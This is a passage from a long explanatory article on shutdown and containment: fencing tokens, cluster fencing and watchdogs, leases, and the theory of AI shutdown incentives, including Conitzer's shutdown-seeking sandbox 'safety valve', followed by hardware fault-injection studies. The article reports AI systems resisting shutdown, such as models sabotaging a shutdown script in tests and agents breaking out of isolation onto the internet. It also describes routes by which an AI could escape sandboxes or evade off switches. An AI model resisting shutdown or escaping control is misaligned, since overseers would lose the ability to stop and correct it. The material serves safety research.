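Kleppmann's solution is to have the database reject the late write. Each time the lead agent grants the lease, it also issues a fencing token, a number that goes up with every grant. The first sub-agent gets 33 and its replacement gets 34, and each attaches its number to every request. Once the database has received a request marked 34, it rejects any marked 33. This works whether the old write was delayed by a frozen process or a slow network, and it doesn't require accurate clocks.

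Checking tokens only on writes can still let an old write through. If the replacement reads the data at 11 seconds without sending its token, and the old write arrives at 12 seconds, the database accepts the write because it has not yet received the newer token. The replacement then works from outdated data and may overwrite the change. Enforcing tokens on all access to the resource, including reads, as Kleppmann advises, prevents this.

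The etcd project, which makes a data store that programs use to coordinate their work, publishes two small programs that demonstrate the failure and the solution. Hazelcast, a similar product, includes fencing tokens in one of its locks.

Kleppmann was criticising Redlock, which issues no such numbers. Redlock's designer, Salvatore Sanfilippo, writing as antirez (2016), replied that many resources can't check a token, for example when a lock controls the movement of physical objects or the use of another company's service. He also found it strange to rely on a lock at all if the resource can already resolve conflicting writes. For resources that can compare values, he suggested that a process record a random token in the resource before starting and write only if that token is still there.

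Sanfilippo is right that tokens don't work everywhere, but this doesn't make an expired lease safer. He accepted that a client may keep working after its lock expires, and argued that every lock with an expiry time has this problem. Where the resource can't check tokens, the designer has to limit freezes and delays or tolerate an occasional second writer.

AI agents often use resources of this kind. An email service normally sends whatever a valid account submits, and it has no record of which sub-agent currently holds the lease. A company can put a gate in front of the service that compares tokens, like the gates that hold outputs until a check passes. The gate can't stop a request it has already let through.

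### Cutting the power, or leaving the node to reset itself

Administrators of computer clusters routinely deal with silent machines. A cluster is a group of computers, called nodes, that take over each other's work. If a silent node is still running when another node takes over, both could write to a shared disc and corrupt its data. The cluster therefore fences the silent node before the takeover, which means cutting it off from shared resources.

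The other nodes usually cut its power. According to ClusterLabs, which maintains the cluster software Pacemaker, this is why fencing is also called STONITH, for "Shoot The Other Node In The Head". SUSE's *Fencing and STONITH* lists several ways to do it, including management controllers built into the node and commands to Amazon's EC2 cloud service, which can stop a virtual machine. The guide also lists fencing that uses locks or reservations on the storage and leaves the node running.

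Nodes that cut a peer's power don't have to trust any software on it, but they must trust that the command reaches the right switch and that the switch reports the result correctly. The command normally travels over a network, and if the network is down, the command may never arrive. The healthy nodes must then either leave the service offline or risk having two writers. If the controller is inside the silent node and the node has lost its electricity supply, the controller may also be dead and unable to confirm anything.

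Alternatively, the node can fence itself. A program called SBD keeps restarting the node's watchdog timer as long as it detects no problem. A node has quorum when it is in contact with enough of the cluster to make decisions, usually a majority. According to Ubuntu's *sbd* manual page, when SBD runs without shared storage, the watchdog resets a node that loses quorum. This works when the network is down because the node doesn't need to receive a command. But if a fault isolates all five nodes of a cluster from each other, none of them can reach a majority, so all five would reset.

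Self-fencing also gives the other nodes no confirmation that the silent node has reset itself. They wait for a set time and then assume it has. ClusterLabs tells administrators to make this wait longer than the watchdog's time limit. It also warns them not to turn on this kind of recovery until SBD is running on every node, and not to stop SBD on any node while the recovery is turned on. Otherwise the other nodes could take over from a node that has no active watchdog and is still writing.

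The Hawk Guide's *Configuring fencing* warns that SBD is less reliable with a software watchdog than with a hardware one. A software watchdog depends on the operating system, which may itself have hung.

Some clusters combine a command from the other nodes with a watchdog. In SBD with a shared disc, the healthy nodes write a "poison pill" message to a part of the disc reserved for the suspect node. The suspect resets itself when it reads the message, and if it is too frozen to read it, its watchdog should reset it. SUSE's *Configuring Node Fencing in a High Availability Cluster* explains that the watchdog is there to make sure misbehaving nodes stop.

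The healthy nodes still have to allow time for this. Debian's manual page recommends that they treat the message as delivered only after twice the watchdog's time limit, so a 5-second watchdog means a 10-second wait. If the ordinary network fails, they can still reach the suspect node through the disc, provided the disc doesn't depend on that network too.

Similarly, a power switch can stop a node if its watchdog is broken, and the watchdog can do so if no command can reach the node.

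### Death by default

In a design with death by default, a process ends unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. Computer scientists also call this apoptotic computing, after apoptosis, the programmed death of cells. Fetzer's watchdogs apply the principle to a whole computer. Some designers of AI chips would apply it to hardware that stops working unless its authorisation is renewed.

Whoever issues the permissions also has a kill switch, because they can end the process by withholding the next one. Unlike a command to stop, this still works if the connection fails, but the process keeps running until its last permission expires. Suppose each sub-agent's permission lasts just over 60 seconds and the issuer renews it every 20 seconds. If the issuer decides to refuse the next renewal, the sub-agent runs for another 40 to 60 seconds. At 200 records a second, the test sub-agent could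 copy another 8,000 to 12,000 records in that time.

Shorter permissions reduce this damage but cause more false trips. With 1,000 sub-agents, the issuer sends 4.32 million renewals a day. Suppose the network loses 1% of them at random. A sub-agent shuts down only if it misses three renewals in a row, which would happen about four times a day across the whole group. If permissions lasted just over 20 seconds, a single lost renewal would shut down a sub-agent, causing about 43,000 false trips a day.

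In practice, messages are often lost together. If the issuer is down for more than a minute, all 1,000 sub-agents die, even if the network rarely loses a message. Spreading the issuer's job among the processes removes this dependence. In RAMCloud's *Distributed Leases*, a design note for a storage system, servers check on each other and stop serving when they appear to be cut off. If a fault disconnects 500 of 1,000 servers, *Distributed Leases* estimates that 250 of them are still serving after the first round of checks, 63 after the second and 4 after the third. A cluster of 100,000 servers needs only about one more round. Until the last disconnected server stops, the connected servers can't safely take over all of the work.

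Death by default stops a misbehaving process only if something outside the process enforces the expiry. Gray and Cheriton designed leases for computers that crash or lose contact, and their design doesn't cover some kinds of arbitrary misbehaviour. A compromised sub-agent could ignore its expiry time and keep running. A supervisor can end the sub-agent's process, or a database can refuse its expired key, without the sub-agent's cooperation.

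Renewal also has to depend on more than whether requests arrive on time, because the test sub-agent would keep sending them while it copied customer records, just as it would keep resetting a watchdog timer. If the sub-agent's permission lapses but its process keeps running, it can still open the customer database with the key it found in the old configuration file, because that key has no expiry date.

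## Theory: AI systems that understand their own off switch

Unlike a jammed valve, which fails to stop a process without planning to, an AI system that can predict its own shutdown may treat the shutdown as one more event to influence. Depending on its goals, it may have a reason to prevent the shutdown, a reason to cause it, or no preference either way.

A gate or a watchdog timer works regardless of the system's preferences, unless the system can tamper with it or persuade a person to. According to Perez, engineers have made real progress on the problem of systems that resist interruption but have no robust solution yet. In this theory, an agent "wants" an outcome if it chooses the actions it expects to produce that outcome, whether or not it feels anything.

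### Reasons to avoid a stop

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a machine whose objective is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, the coffee never arrives, so a sufficiently intelligent machine has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed a survival instinct into it. Russell expects the same of "more or less any definite objective", in a passage that Conitzer quotes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*.

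The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the argument goes that far. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that an agent may have several goals at once. Staying on helps it fetch the coffee, but it may also have the goal of respecting people's wishes, and that goal may carry more weight. Whether the agent resists shutdown then depends on its mix of goals, which Russell's argument does not specify.

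Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to show that an agent is likely to resist shutdown, without specifying its goals. They assumed that training determines what an agent values only in the situations it meets during training. Suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can either shut down or move to a state it can keep returning to. For any set of rewards that makes shutdown the best choice, there is an equally likely set with the rewards of those two outcomes swapped. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, the swapped set makes shutdown worse than the alternative. The chance that the agent favours shutdown is therefore at most a half, and it falls as the number of alternatives grows.

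Thorstad rejects the assumption that the swapped rewards are equally likely, because training also shapes behaviour in new situations. A model that has learned to refuse one kind of theft will usually refuse another. This is a good objection to the theorem, but it doesn't show that models learn to accept shutdown. Thorstad agrees that training may include too few shutdown requests. In tests, some language models have sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a task.

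### Learning from interruptions

An agent can learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about its off switch. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for an outdoor delivery and 7 for an indoor one. Staff stop half its outdoor trips because of traffic, and those trips earn nothing. The robot's outdoor average falls to 5 points, so it starts choosing indoor deliveries. The staff only wanted to stop particular trips, but they have taught the robot to stay indoors. If each stop had earned it points, it might have learned to seek stops instead.

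Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this problem in 2016. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), their approach treats an interruption as something that temporarily forces the agent to act differently. Off-policy learning methods estimate what the best available actions would earn, whatever the agent actually did. A robot using such a method would still value an outdoor trip at 10 points, because stopping halfway was not its best available action. If the frequency of interruptions is limited, these methods learn the same behaviour as they would have without interruptions.

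The agent needs no particular preference about its off switch, but its learning rule has to keep interruptions out of its estimates. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only certain algorithms, and only in the long run. The guarantee also applies only to what an agent learns from past interruptions, so it doesn't remove a forward-planning agent's incentive to prevent the next one.

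*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a small simulation in which a learner, the "child", could disable the "mother" who supervised it, after which nothing interrupted its reward. The child often switched her off in all five runs of each version when she supervised it by interrupting its reward, but almost never when she corrected it instead. In this simulation, stopping the child from switching her off required a reward for looking after her that was at least about 82% of the child's own reward. A designer who raised the child's own reward would therefore have to raise the reward for looking after her too.

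### How the sign of the reward matters

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies an ideal agent that always picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. Death means that the agent receives no more input and takes no more actions. It therefore earns no more reward, so being dead has a value of zero.

If an agent knows its environment and all its rewards are zero or positive, it avoids an action that would certainly kill it. If the rewards are all negative, it seeks such an action. Death counts as zero reward, so an agent that expects to earn 0.6 points per step avoids it. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the agent expects to lose 0.4 points per step and seeks death to end the losses.

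Subtracting the same amount from every reward usually makes no difference to such an agent, because its options keep their order. It matters here because the implicit reward for death stays at zero while the other rewards fall. A designer can remove the effect by giving death an explicit reward and shifting it along with the others.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent built this way would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, without anyone having to specify a trigger. They acknowledged that such an agent would be dangerous in itself, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to self-destruct would be hard.

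Martin and colleagues also studied AIXI, an ideal agent that has to learn what its environment is like. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it becomes more confident that it was never in danger, because the only contrary evidence would be its own death, which it can't learn from.

Suppose an agent initially considers it equally likely that it is safe or that it has a 10% chance of dying each day. After surviving for 30 days, it gives the second hypothesis a probability of only about 4%, even if that hypothesis is true. Under fairly general conditions, AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying on the path it actually takes falls towards zero, whatever the true risk. But if AIXI never takes a risky action, it may go on believing that the action would kill it.

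No computer can run AIXI, so these results don't predict how a particular product will behave. But they show that a small difference in how designers specify rewards can determine whether an agent seeks or avoids being stopped.

### Designs that seek shutdown

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed making shutdown the AI's goal. Conitzer describes two parts of their proposal: the designers ensure that an AI with dangerous capabilities can use them to reach a shutdown button, and they offer the AI access to the button in return for completing tasks. An AI too weak to reach the button itself would complete tasks to gain access, but a dangerous one would shut itself down immediately.

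The AI has to want shutdown more than anything else and believe that people will shut it down as agreed. If it can't press the shutdown button itself and doesn't trust people to do it, it has a reason to threaten or trick them into pressing it.

Conitzer's "safety valve", presented at a 2026 conference on AI safety, develops the same idea. It has these parts:

- An inner sandbox, which is a restricted environment for running software, holds the AI. It is just strong enough that an escape would start to worry the developers, and no stronger.
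- Outside it is a simple, fast and reliable stop button.
- An outer sandbox surrounds both. The developers make it as hard and slow to escape from as they can.
- A narrow interface, such as a text chat, lets the AI do useful work for people.
- The AI's primary goal is to shut itself down with the button. Its second goal, if it fails at the first, is to be helpful through the interface.

Useful work is the best the AI can do unless it can escape from the inner sandbox, in which case it escapes and presses the button. Its ability to escape therefore triggers the shutdown, and no person has to recognise that ability.

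Every dangerous capability needs its own quick route to shutdown. To cover unrestricted internet access, Conitzer suggests a public website that shuts the AI down if anyone visits it, including a person the AI has persuaded to do so. To cover manipulation more directly, the inner sandbox could open when the AI solves puzzles about what other people believe, as long as the puzzles are easier than manipulating a real person.

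In the online shop, the equivalent would be a decoy key that ends the session of any sub-agent that uses it. If a shutdown-seeking sub-agent could search old configuration files for keys, it would use the decoy before the live one. The test sub-agent in the example has the goal of finishing its tests, so it would stop only if it happened to try the decoy.

Ordinary tripwires monitor an AI for dangerous plans or actions, which gives a capable AI a reason to hide them. Conitzer's AI has a reason to set off the tripwire, so the developers don't have to outwit it.

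### Conitzer's theorem and its assumptions

Conitzer sketches an informal theorem. It describes an AI by a list of scores, one for each capability, and calls one AI less capable than another if it is lower on every score. The theorem assumes that for every dangerous level of capability there is a lower level such that:

1. An AI at the lower level or above can escape from the inner sandbox.
2. The developers try out an AI between the two levels, and finish evaluating it before they try a more powerful one.
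3. That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. The developers then immediately stop creating more powerful AI.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever creates a dangerous AI, because an earlier AI will have shut itself down and ended the programme. The theorem's proof is one sentence long. Conitzer says the assumptions are strong, and he wrote them down partly to show how hard a foolproof version would be.

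For the escape assumption to hold, the developers must anticipate every dangerous capability and provide an exit for each. Lopsided systems are a particular problem. An AI might be brilliant at finding software flaws but have no skill in persuasion. If zero is the lowest possible score, no other AI can score lower on both skills, so the theorem doesn't cover this one. A looser definition of "less capable" could fix this, but the sandbox would still need an exit for every such mix of skills. Conitzer notes that the valve might still help if the developers miss a capability, because one they did plan for may appear first.

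The second assumption rules out large jumps between successive models. Suppose the inner sandbox opens at a score of 50 and an AI becomes dangerous at 70 on the same scale. If each new model gains less than 20 points, at least one must land between those scores. A jump from 45 to 75 would give the developers no warning.

Testing one copy may also miss what a group can do. Perez recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate during a test and broke out onto the open internet. A valve calibrated on a single agent could have been too strong for that agent and still useless against the group.

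The third assumption may be the weakest. Developers can't simply install a goal in a language model, because its training also influences what it does. Conitzer gives the example of a model trained to complete every objective it receives. If told to shut down first and do useful work second, this model might delay the shutdown until it had done the work, possibly by making major changes in the world. A model might also pursue the right goal only under the conditions in which its developers tested it. The valve also relies on the model pressing the button at once, so Conitzer recommends puzzles that an AI solves immediately or never.

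The fourth assumption concerns how developers respond when an AI keeps shutting itself down. They have no product, and the quickest remedy is to restart the AI in a stronger inner sandbox. If they raise the score needed to escape from 50 to 60 and then to 68, each restart brings them closer to the danger at 70, and the next model is more likely to jump past the button. Conitzer fears an arms race in which developers take bigger and bigger risks this way. A restart would be reasonable if they first studied what had happened and learned something that justified it, but the theorem does not allow for that.

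### How a shutdown-seeking AI could do harm

An AI whose only goal is to be off might choose a terrible way to shut down. Conitzer's extreme example is blowing up the world. If the goal is instead to press the off button, the AI might find a way to press it without shutting down, then gather resources to press it repeatedly. Conitzer's compromise is to give the AI the goal of shutting down by pressing the button.

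The AI could also build other powerful AI systems before it stops, to make sure it stays off. These would be like the scheduled jobs that a halted agent leaves behind, except that they could act on their own. Or it might delay its shutdown while it changes the world to make its plan more likely to succeed. Conitzer hopes that research on AI systems that change their surroundings as little as possible would help here.

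A stranger possibility is that the AI helps other AI systems to shut down. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent should treat its own decision as evidence of what similar agents will decide. An AI that helps others would then have reason to expect their help, so it might take further actions in the world before pressing its own button. This doesn't follow under theories that count only what an action causes. Developers could specify that the AI should shut down without help from other AI systems, which Conitzer thinks might be enough.

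Self-termination may also be unsafe if it happens after people have come to depend on the AI. For example, an AI might work well for years, then shut itself down because someone publishes a discovery that would help it escape. Older models may not be usable as replacements, because the same discovery could let them escape too.

Conitzer thinks developers could solve the opposite problem, an AI that spends all its time trying to escape, by making it best for the AI to give up after a short while. The larger difficulty is specifying a goal that rules out every harmful route to shutdown. The goal must be to stop quickly and by the intended means, and it must not include anything that requires action beforehand.

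### Leaving the decision with a person

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot has a reason to let a person stop it. Its only goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know how good the action it is considering would be for them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance that the action helps the person by 10 points and a 40% chance that it harms them by 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always knows whether the action would help, they allow it only when it would, so waiting for their decision is worth 6 points on average.

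Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting for the person's decision is never worse than the robot's other options. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would help or do harm. If the person then switches the robot off, that decision gives it information it lacked.

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, however, waiting is worth 6 − 10e points, so it beats acting only if e is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure the action is good, it waits only if e is below 5%. With equal stakes, the robot defers only if it thinks the person is less likely than itself to be wrong.

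For a robot whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the incentive to wait is

σ² × (the person's sensitivity to value) − |μ| × (the chance that the person overrules the robot)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance of that estimate. Sensitivity measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. A more uncertain robot has a stronger reason to wait, and a robot with a more erratic supervisor has a weaker one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer an off button, because it knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't know when to press the button.

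In the game, self-termination is the robot's better choice when it expects the action to do harm and doesn't trust the person's judgment.

The robot will let the person stop it only if it wants what is good for the person, is unsure what that is, and believes that the person's decision is informative. It must also have no better source of information, or it may disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. But a robot that is too unsure can't pick useful actions to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot's usefulness fell more steeply as uncertainty rose when it had more actions to choose from.

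Sven Neth replied in *Off-switching not guaranteed* with two reasons why AI agents might not defer. They might not value learning in the way the proof requires, and even if they do, they might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) defend a version of the game against similar criticisms. They model people who sometimes state the wrong preference, and find that the robot can have a reason to defer to them only if it tracks its own uncertainty. They also prove that a person has no incentive to lie to a robot that is maximising that person's preferences. But they accept that it is an open problem how an AI should keep updating its beliefs, and that the guarantee fails if the person and the AI have different beliefs about the world.

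Benavoli and colleagues also criticise how companies collect preferences for training language models. People usually have to choose between two answers even when they find them impossible to compare. They may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, which makes them look unreliable. In the game, a robot that is certain of its own estimates never defers to a person who appears unreliable. Letting people say they can't compare two answers would avoid this mistake.

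### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. He proved that these requirements conflict for a wide class of agents.

Suppose the agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. If it prefers the future it expects with the button unpressed, it will prevent the press. If it prefers the future with the button pressed, it will cause the press, as a shutdown-seeking AI would. Only an agent with no preference between the two futures has no reason to interfere. According to Benavoli and colleagues, a second result is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one of them.

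Thorstad sets out six assumptions behind the first theorem. Five concern consistent choice. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering, not about tampering itself.

Thorstad thinks the sixth may fail once someone has asked the agent to stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes would rather obey the request than defy it, even if it would have preferred to continue had no one asked. The request is also evidence that continuing may be disastrous, much as in the off-switch game. Thornley argued that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering. Thorstad replies that this training is necessary only if the agent is otherwise willing to ignore an urgent warning and cause a catastrophe.

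Thorstad's reply is plausible for a well-trained agent facing an obvious disaster. It is less reassuring about the test sub-agent, because a request to stop copying records signals a much smaller harm, and an attacker may have planted an instruction to disregard such requests.

In later work, Thornley and colleagues tried to remove the preference the theorem relies on by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well in both short and long runs, but it doesn't favour either length. In small grid worlds where agents collect coins, the trained agents came close to this ideal.

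Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can add three more by pressing a button that delays its shutdown. An ordinary learner presses it to collect more coins. A fully neutral agent has no motive to stay on, but it still presses the button half the time, however many coins the longer run would bring. It also has no reason to stop itself when something goes wrong, so self-termination would need a separate trigger.

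### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues avoid the conflict by making the agent's preference about shutdown depend on the command. The agent prefers to be off if the person says "shut down" and to stay on otherwise. They prove that if the agent's preferences about shutdown and about its tasks are independent of each other, it can satisfy Thornley's first two requirements in every case only if its preference about shutdown depends on the command.

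One way to build such an agent is to give it a bonus for following the command. The bonus has to be larger than anything the agent could gain by disobeying. Suppose the bonus is 100 points and each task is worth 30. An agent with three tasks left would shut down, because it would lose only 90 points by doing so, but an agent with four tasks left would lose 120 and so would keep working. No fixed bonus is large enough for every list of tasks, and an infinite one would make all tasks look equally good.

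Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank the two goals instead of adding them up. The agent first compares its options by whether they follow the shutdown command, and considers the value of its tasks only to break ties, so no number of tasks can outweigh the command. While the command is to stay on, the agent pursues its tasks normally and has no reason to shut itself down.

They warn against using examples of people's choices to teach an agent this ranking. If the examples don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the agent learns whichever preference was more common and applies it everywhere. They recommend building the ranking in and using examples only to teach the tasks, but they leave open how to do this in practice. The agent's surroundings must also be able to cope when it stops, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot.

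This design works only if the agent wants to follow the command above everything else and knows what the command is. The mathematical model assumes that the agent receives the command without error, but real agents can receive forged commands. In Perez's case, an agent shut itself down for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. An agent that gives stop commands absolute priority would obey every forgery it failed to recognise, however important its current task was.

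## Experiments: how often faulty computers and engineered cells stop in time

Researchers test whether a real computer halts before its faults do harm by fault injection. They put a known fault into a running system, let it continue its work, and compare the result with that of a healthy copy. Each run ends in one of four ways:

- The fault has no effect outside the system.
- The system halts before a wrong output leaves it.
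- The system halts, but a wrong output has already left.
- The system never halts, and nothing indicates that its output is wrong.

The last two outcomes break the fail-stop property. Engineers also call a computer fail-silent if it produces either correct outputs or none. Many injected faults never have any effect, so a system looks safer if researchers include those runs when they calculate its failure rate.

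### Electrical faults and programming errors

Designers traditionally made computers fail-silent by duplicating much of their hardware or software. Madeira and Silva (1994), in *Experimental evaluation of the fail-silent behavior in computers without error masking*, tested whether a single computer could come close with simple checks on its behaviour, such as memory protection, which stops a program that tries to use memory outside its own area. They injected about 20,000 faults into two systems by disturbing signals at the chips' pins. The checks reduced the share of faults that caused a fail-silent violation from as much as 46% to between 0.4% and 2.3%.

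The results depended heavily on the computer, the program and the type of fault, so a rate measured on one machine is a poor guide to the rate on another. *Experimental evaluation of the fail-silent behaviour in programs with consistency checks* (Rela, Madeira and Silva, 1996) cites earlier research in which more than 10% of faults could get past simple checks. The pin tests left out programming errors, and they covered faults inside a chip only if those faults would produce the same signals at its pins as the tests did.

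In 1998, two computer scientists at the University of Michigan tested how faults affected Postgres, a database system. They ran it on a simulated workstation so that they could repeat each run exactly, with and without the faults. They used 13 types of fault, from flipped bits in memory to imitations of common programming mistakes, such as skipping a lock or writing "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than". For each type, they counted 50 runs in which a fault became active. Postgres normally continued after minor warnings, but they made it halt at any warning.

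Postgres halted in 55% of the 650 runs. In 46 runs, or 7% of the total, it halted only after writing wrong data to disc, so about one halt in eight came too late. The median delay between the fault and its detection was 4.3 million instructions across all runs, and 13.8 million in the runs that corrupted the disc.

Postgres groups its changes into transactions and can undo an unfinished one. When the researchers used this feature to reverse recent changes, the number of runs that left wrong data on the disc fell from 46 to 15. In most of those 15, the fault went undetected until after the transaction containing the wrong data was complete.

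This kind of undo works because the database controls its own disc. The Michigan researchers did not measure how often a faulty program sends wrong messages to other machines, which is closer to what happens when an AI agent sends emails. They also tested only one program, and their simulated mistakes may not match those programmers make.

### Two processors and a delay

*A Generic Dual Core Architecture with Error Containment* (Kottke and Steininger, 2004) describes a chip for safety-critical car electronics, such as anti-lock brakes, that holds back outputs until they pass a check. Two identical processor cores on the chip run the same instructions. The master core controls the memory and other devices, while the checker core only supplies results for comparison. If the results differ, the chip signals an error.

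A power spike could cause the same error in both cores, and their results would then match despite being wrong. The checker therefore runs 1.5 clock cycles behind the master, so that a spike hits the two at different points in their computation and leaves different errors. But with this delay, the master may write a wrong value to memory before the checker's result is ready.

Kottke and Steininger solved this with a delay unit on the master's outgoing data. It holds each write for two clock cycles, until the comparison is complete. If the cores disagree, the unit turns the write into a read, which leaves the memory unchanged. Ordinary reads pass through without the delay.

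The circuits that compare the cores also check themselves. They report on two wires, which carry opposite values when the circuits detect no fault and swap those values at every check, so a wire stuck at one value shows up as a fault.

Kottke and Steininger tested the design with stuck-at faults, which hold one point in a circuit permanently at 0 or 1. They injected both kinds at the input of every logic gate, with and without the delay unit.

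| | Without delay unit | With delay unit |
|---|---|---|
| Faults injected | 114,662 | 117,410 |
| Faults with any visible sign during the test program | 106,399 | 107,792 |
| Detected only after a wrong write | 15,619 | 0 |
| Detected during a wrong write | 0 | 320 |
| Wrong output never detected | 0 | 0 |

Both versions detected every fault that had an effect, within two clock cycles. But without the delay unit, almost 15% of these faults had already changed something outside the processor before they were detected. The delay unit reduced that to 320 cases, all from faults in the circuits around the cores. In those cases the chip detected the error during the write, so the system could identify which data to repair.

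The full coverage that Kottke and Steininger report applies to single stuck-at faults. They analysed clock and power supply failures without injecting them, and they inferred from the stuck-at results that the design would also catch brief disturbances. They never disturbed both cores at once, although the 1.5-cycle offset is meant to reduce that danger. A design error would escape detection because both cores share it. According to *A Survey of Checker Architectures* (Kalayappan and Sarangi, 2013), detecting such an error requires a check on the program's results that doesn't depend on how the processor works.

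### Processors that are wrong without any sign of error

Stuck-at faults are easy to inject, but *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) calls them a grossly inaccurate model of manufacturing defects. A real defect may produce errors only at a certain voltage or temperature, or after a particular sequence of instructions.

Mitra and colleagues studied defective chips in Google's data centres. They estimate that about 1,000 chips in every million cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally but its result is wrong. Across 11 types of machine, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million. These are minimum figures, because tests miss some defects. Designers of large systems often assume that a hardware error will make a program crash or hang, and Mitra and colleagues conclude that this assumption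 no longer holds.

Defective machine-learning chips running training jobs had a median rate of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. A cluster of 10,000 chips with ten defective ones at this error rate would produce a wrong output every four or five days.

The same defect can halt one program and silently corrupt another, so a crash can help reveal a machine that also corrupts data. On one type of machine, Google found 49% of the defective machines through crashes and other suspicious events, and 12% through tests before deployment. If most of a machine's operating system crashes occurred on a single core, and in several different parts of the code, Google tested that core thoroughly. More than 70% of the cores selected this way silently corrupted data.

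Detection can take weeks or months. Meta (2025) runs tests during maintenance that take 45 to 60 days to cover all its machines. Tests that run alongside normal work are faster. Meta (2022) reported that within 15 days these tests found 70% of the corruption that maintenance tests might take six months to find. Only the maintenance tests could find the other 30%.

A processor could also check itself by doing each step twice and comparing the results. Under Kalayappan and Sarangi's rules, this detects only transient faults, which are gone by the second attempt. Detecting a permanent fault requires separate hardware or a check on some property that every correct result has.

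Real defects are less regular than these rules suggest. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) modified programs to repeat individual instructions with the same inputs and compare the answers. They ran the programs on more than 3,000 Google servers suspected or known to be defective, and detected defects in 100 of them. The repeated instructions exposed 39% more defective servers than the programs' own checks on their final output. Many defective processors gave two different answers because their internal state had changed between the attempts.

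This method can't detect an error that is the same every time. It also needs long and varied programs. Only one of the defective servers that Vavelidou and colleagues analysed produced errors in tests of a single instruction, so a short self-test at start-up would have missed nearly all of them.

### Silent errors in AI training

Training a large language model can use thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, for weeks or months. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), silent corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions during the training of Meta's Llama 3. This figure excludes corruption that did not interrupt training. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) warns that such errors let training continue from a corrupted state and can build up over billions of updates.

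In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The GPUs gave wrong results but otherwise looked healthy, with normal error counters, temperatures and clock speeds, so a stop triggered by any of these would have missed the fault. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs. When engineers replayed the work that had exposed the faults, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

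In one case, a GPU miscalculated the size of a block of data. The program crashed later, at a correct line of code, which misled the engineers about where the fault was. In another case, the engineers ran the same training job ten times from the same saved state. The model's error measure jumped at different points in some runs and stayed normal in others.

ByteDance now diagnoses such faults by comparing copies, much as Schneider's storage computers do. Once someone notices an anomaly, its SDCHunter system splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares short summaries of their results. This adds 3% to the running time. SDCHunter then finds the group of GPUs where the results diverge and replays the faulty step there in more detail. It had resolved 40 incidents by publication, but it can't prevent the first wrong result because it starts only after an anomaly.

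The comparison works only if healthy GPUs produce exactly the same results, so Zheng and colleagues had to keep the order of every calculation the same. This did not slow training, but checking the output of every operation added 684% to the running time. Heavy monitoring also lowered the error rate on two of the defective GPUs, probably by changing the timing of their work, so a more thorough check could hide the fault it is meant to detect.

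Google and ByteDance disagree about the cause. Mitra and colleagues attribute the problem to manufacturing defects, some of which show up only after months of use. Zheng and colleagues attribute it mainly to wear, because only a quarter of their cases appeared before deployment and 40% appeared after about a year. Either way, a chip that passed every test when new may later become unreliable.

Researchers are now also studying silent data corruption by injecting faults in simulation. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* reports three million simulator-hours of faults injected into the logic gates of a modelled data-centre GPU. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) simulates intermittent faults during model training and finds that a fault in one place can seriously corrupt the training. The researchers used simulation because they could rarely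 train on faulty hardware, and couldn't control the faults when they did.

### Bacteria that kill themselves

Experiments on engineered bacteria can show what happens to a self-termination mechanism over many generations, which these experiments can't because processors don't reproduce. Biologists who want to use such bacteria outside the laboratory, for example as medicines, have built genetic "kill switches" to stop them from spreading. Despite the name, the cell senses its surroundings and kills itself, without anyone outside operating the switch.

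Chan, Lee and colleagues described one such design in *"Deadman" and "Passcode" microbial kill switches for bacterial containment* (2016). The Deadman switch works like this:

1. The cell carries two genes, each of which makes a protein that blocks the other gene. Only one of them can dominate at a time.
2. In the laboratory, the biologists add a chemical that disables one of the proteins. The other protein then dominates, and it also blocks the production of a toxin.
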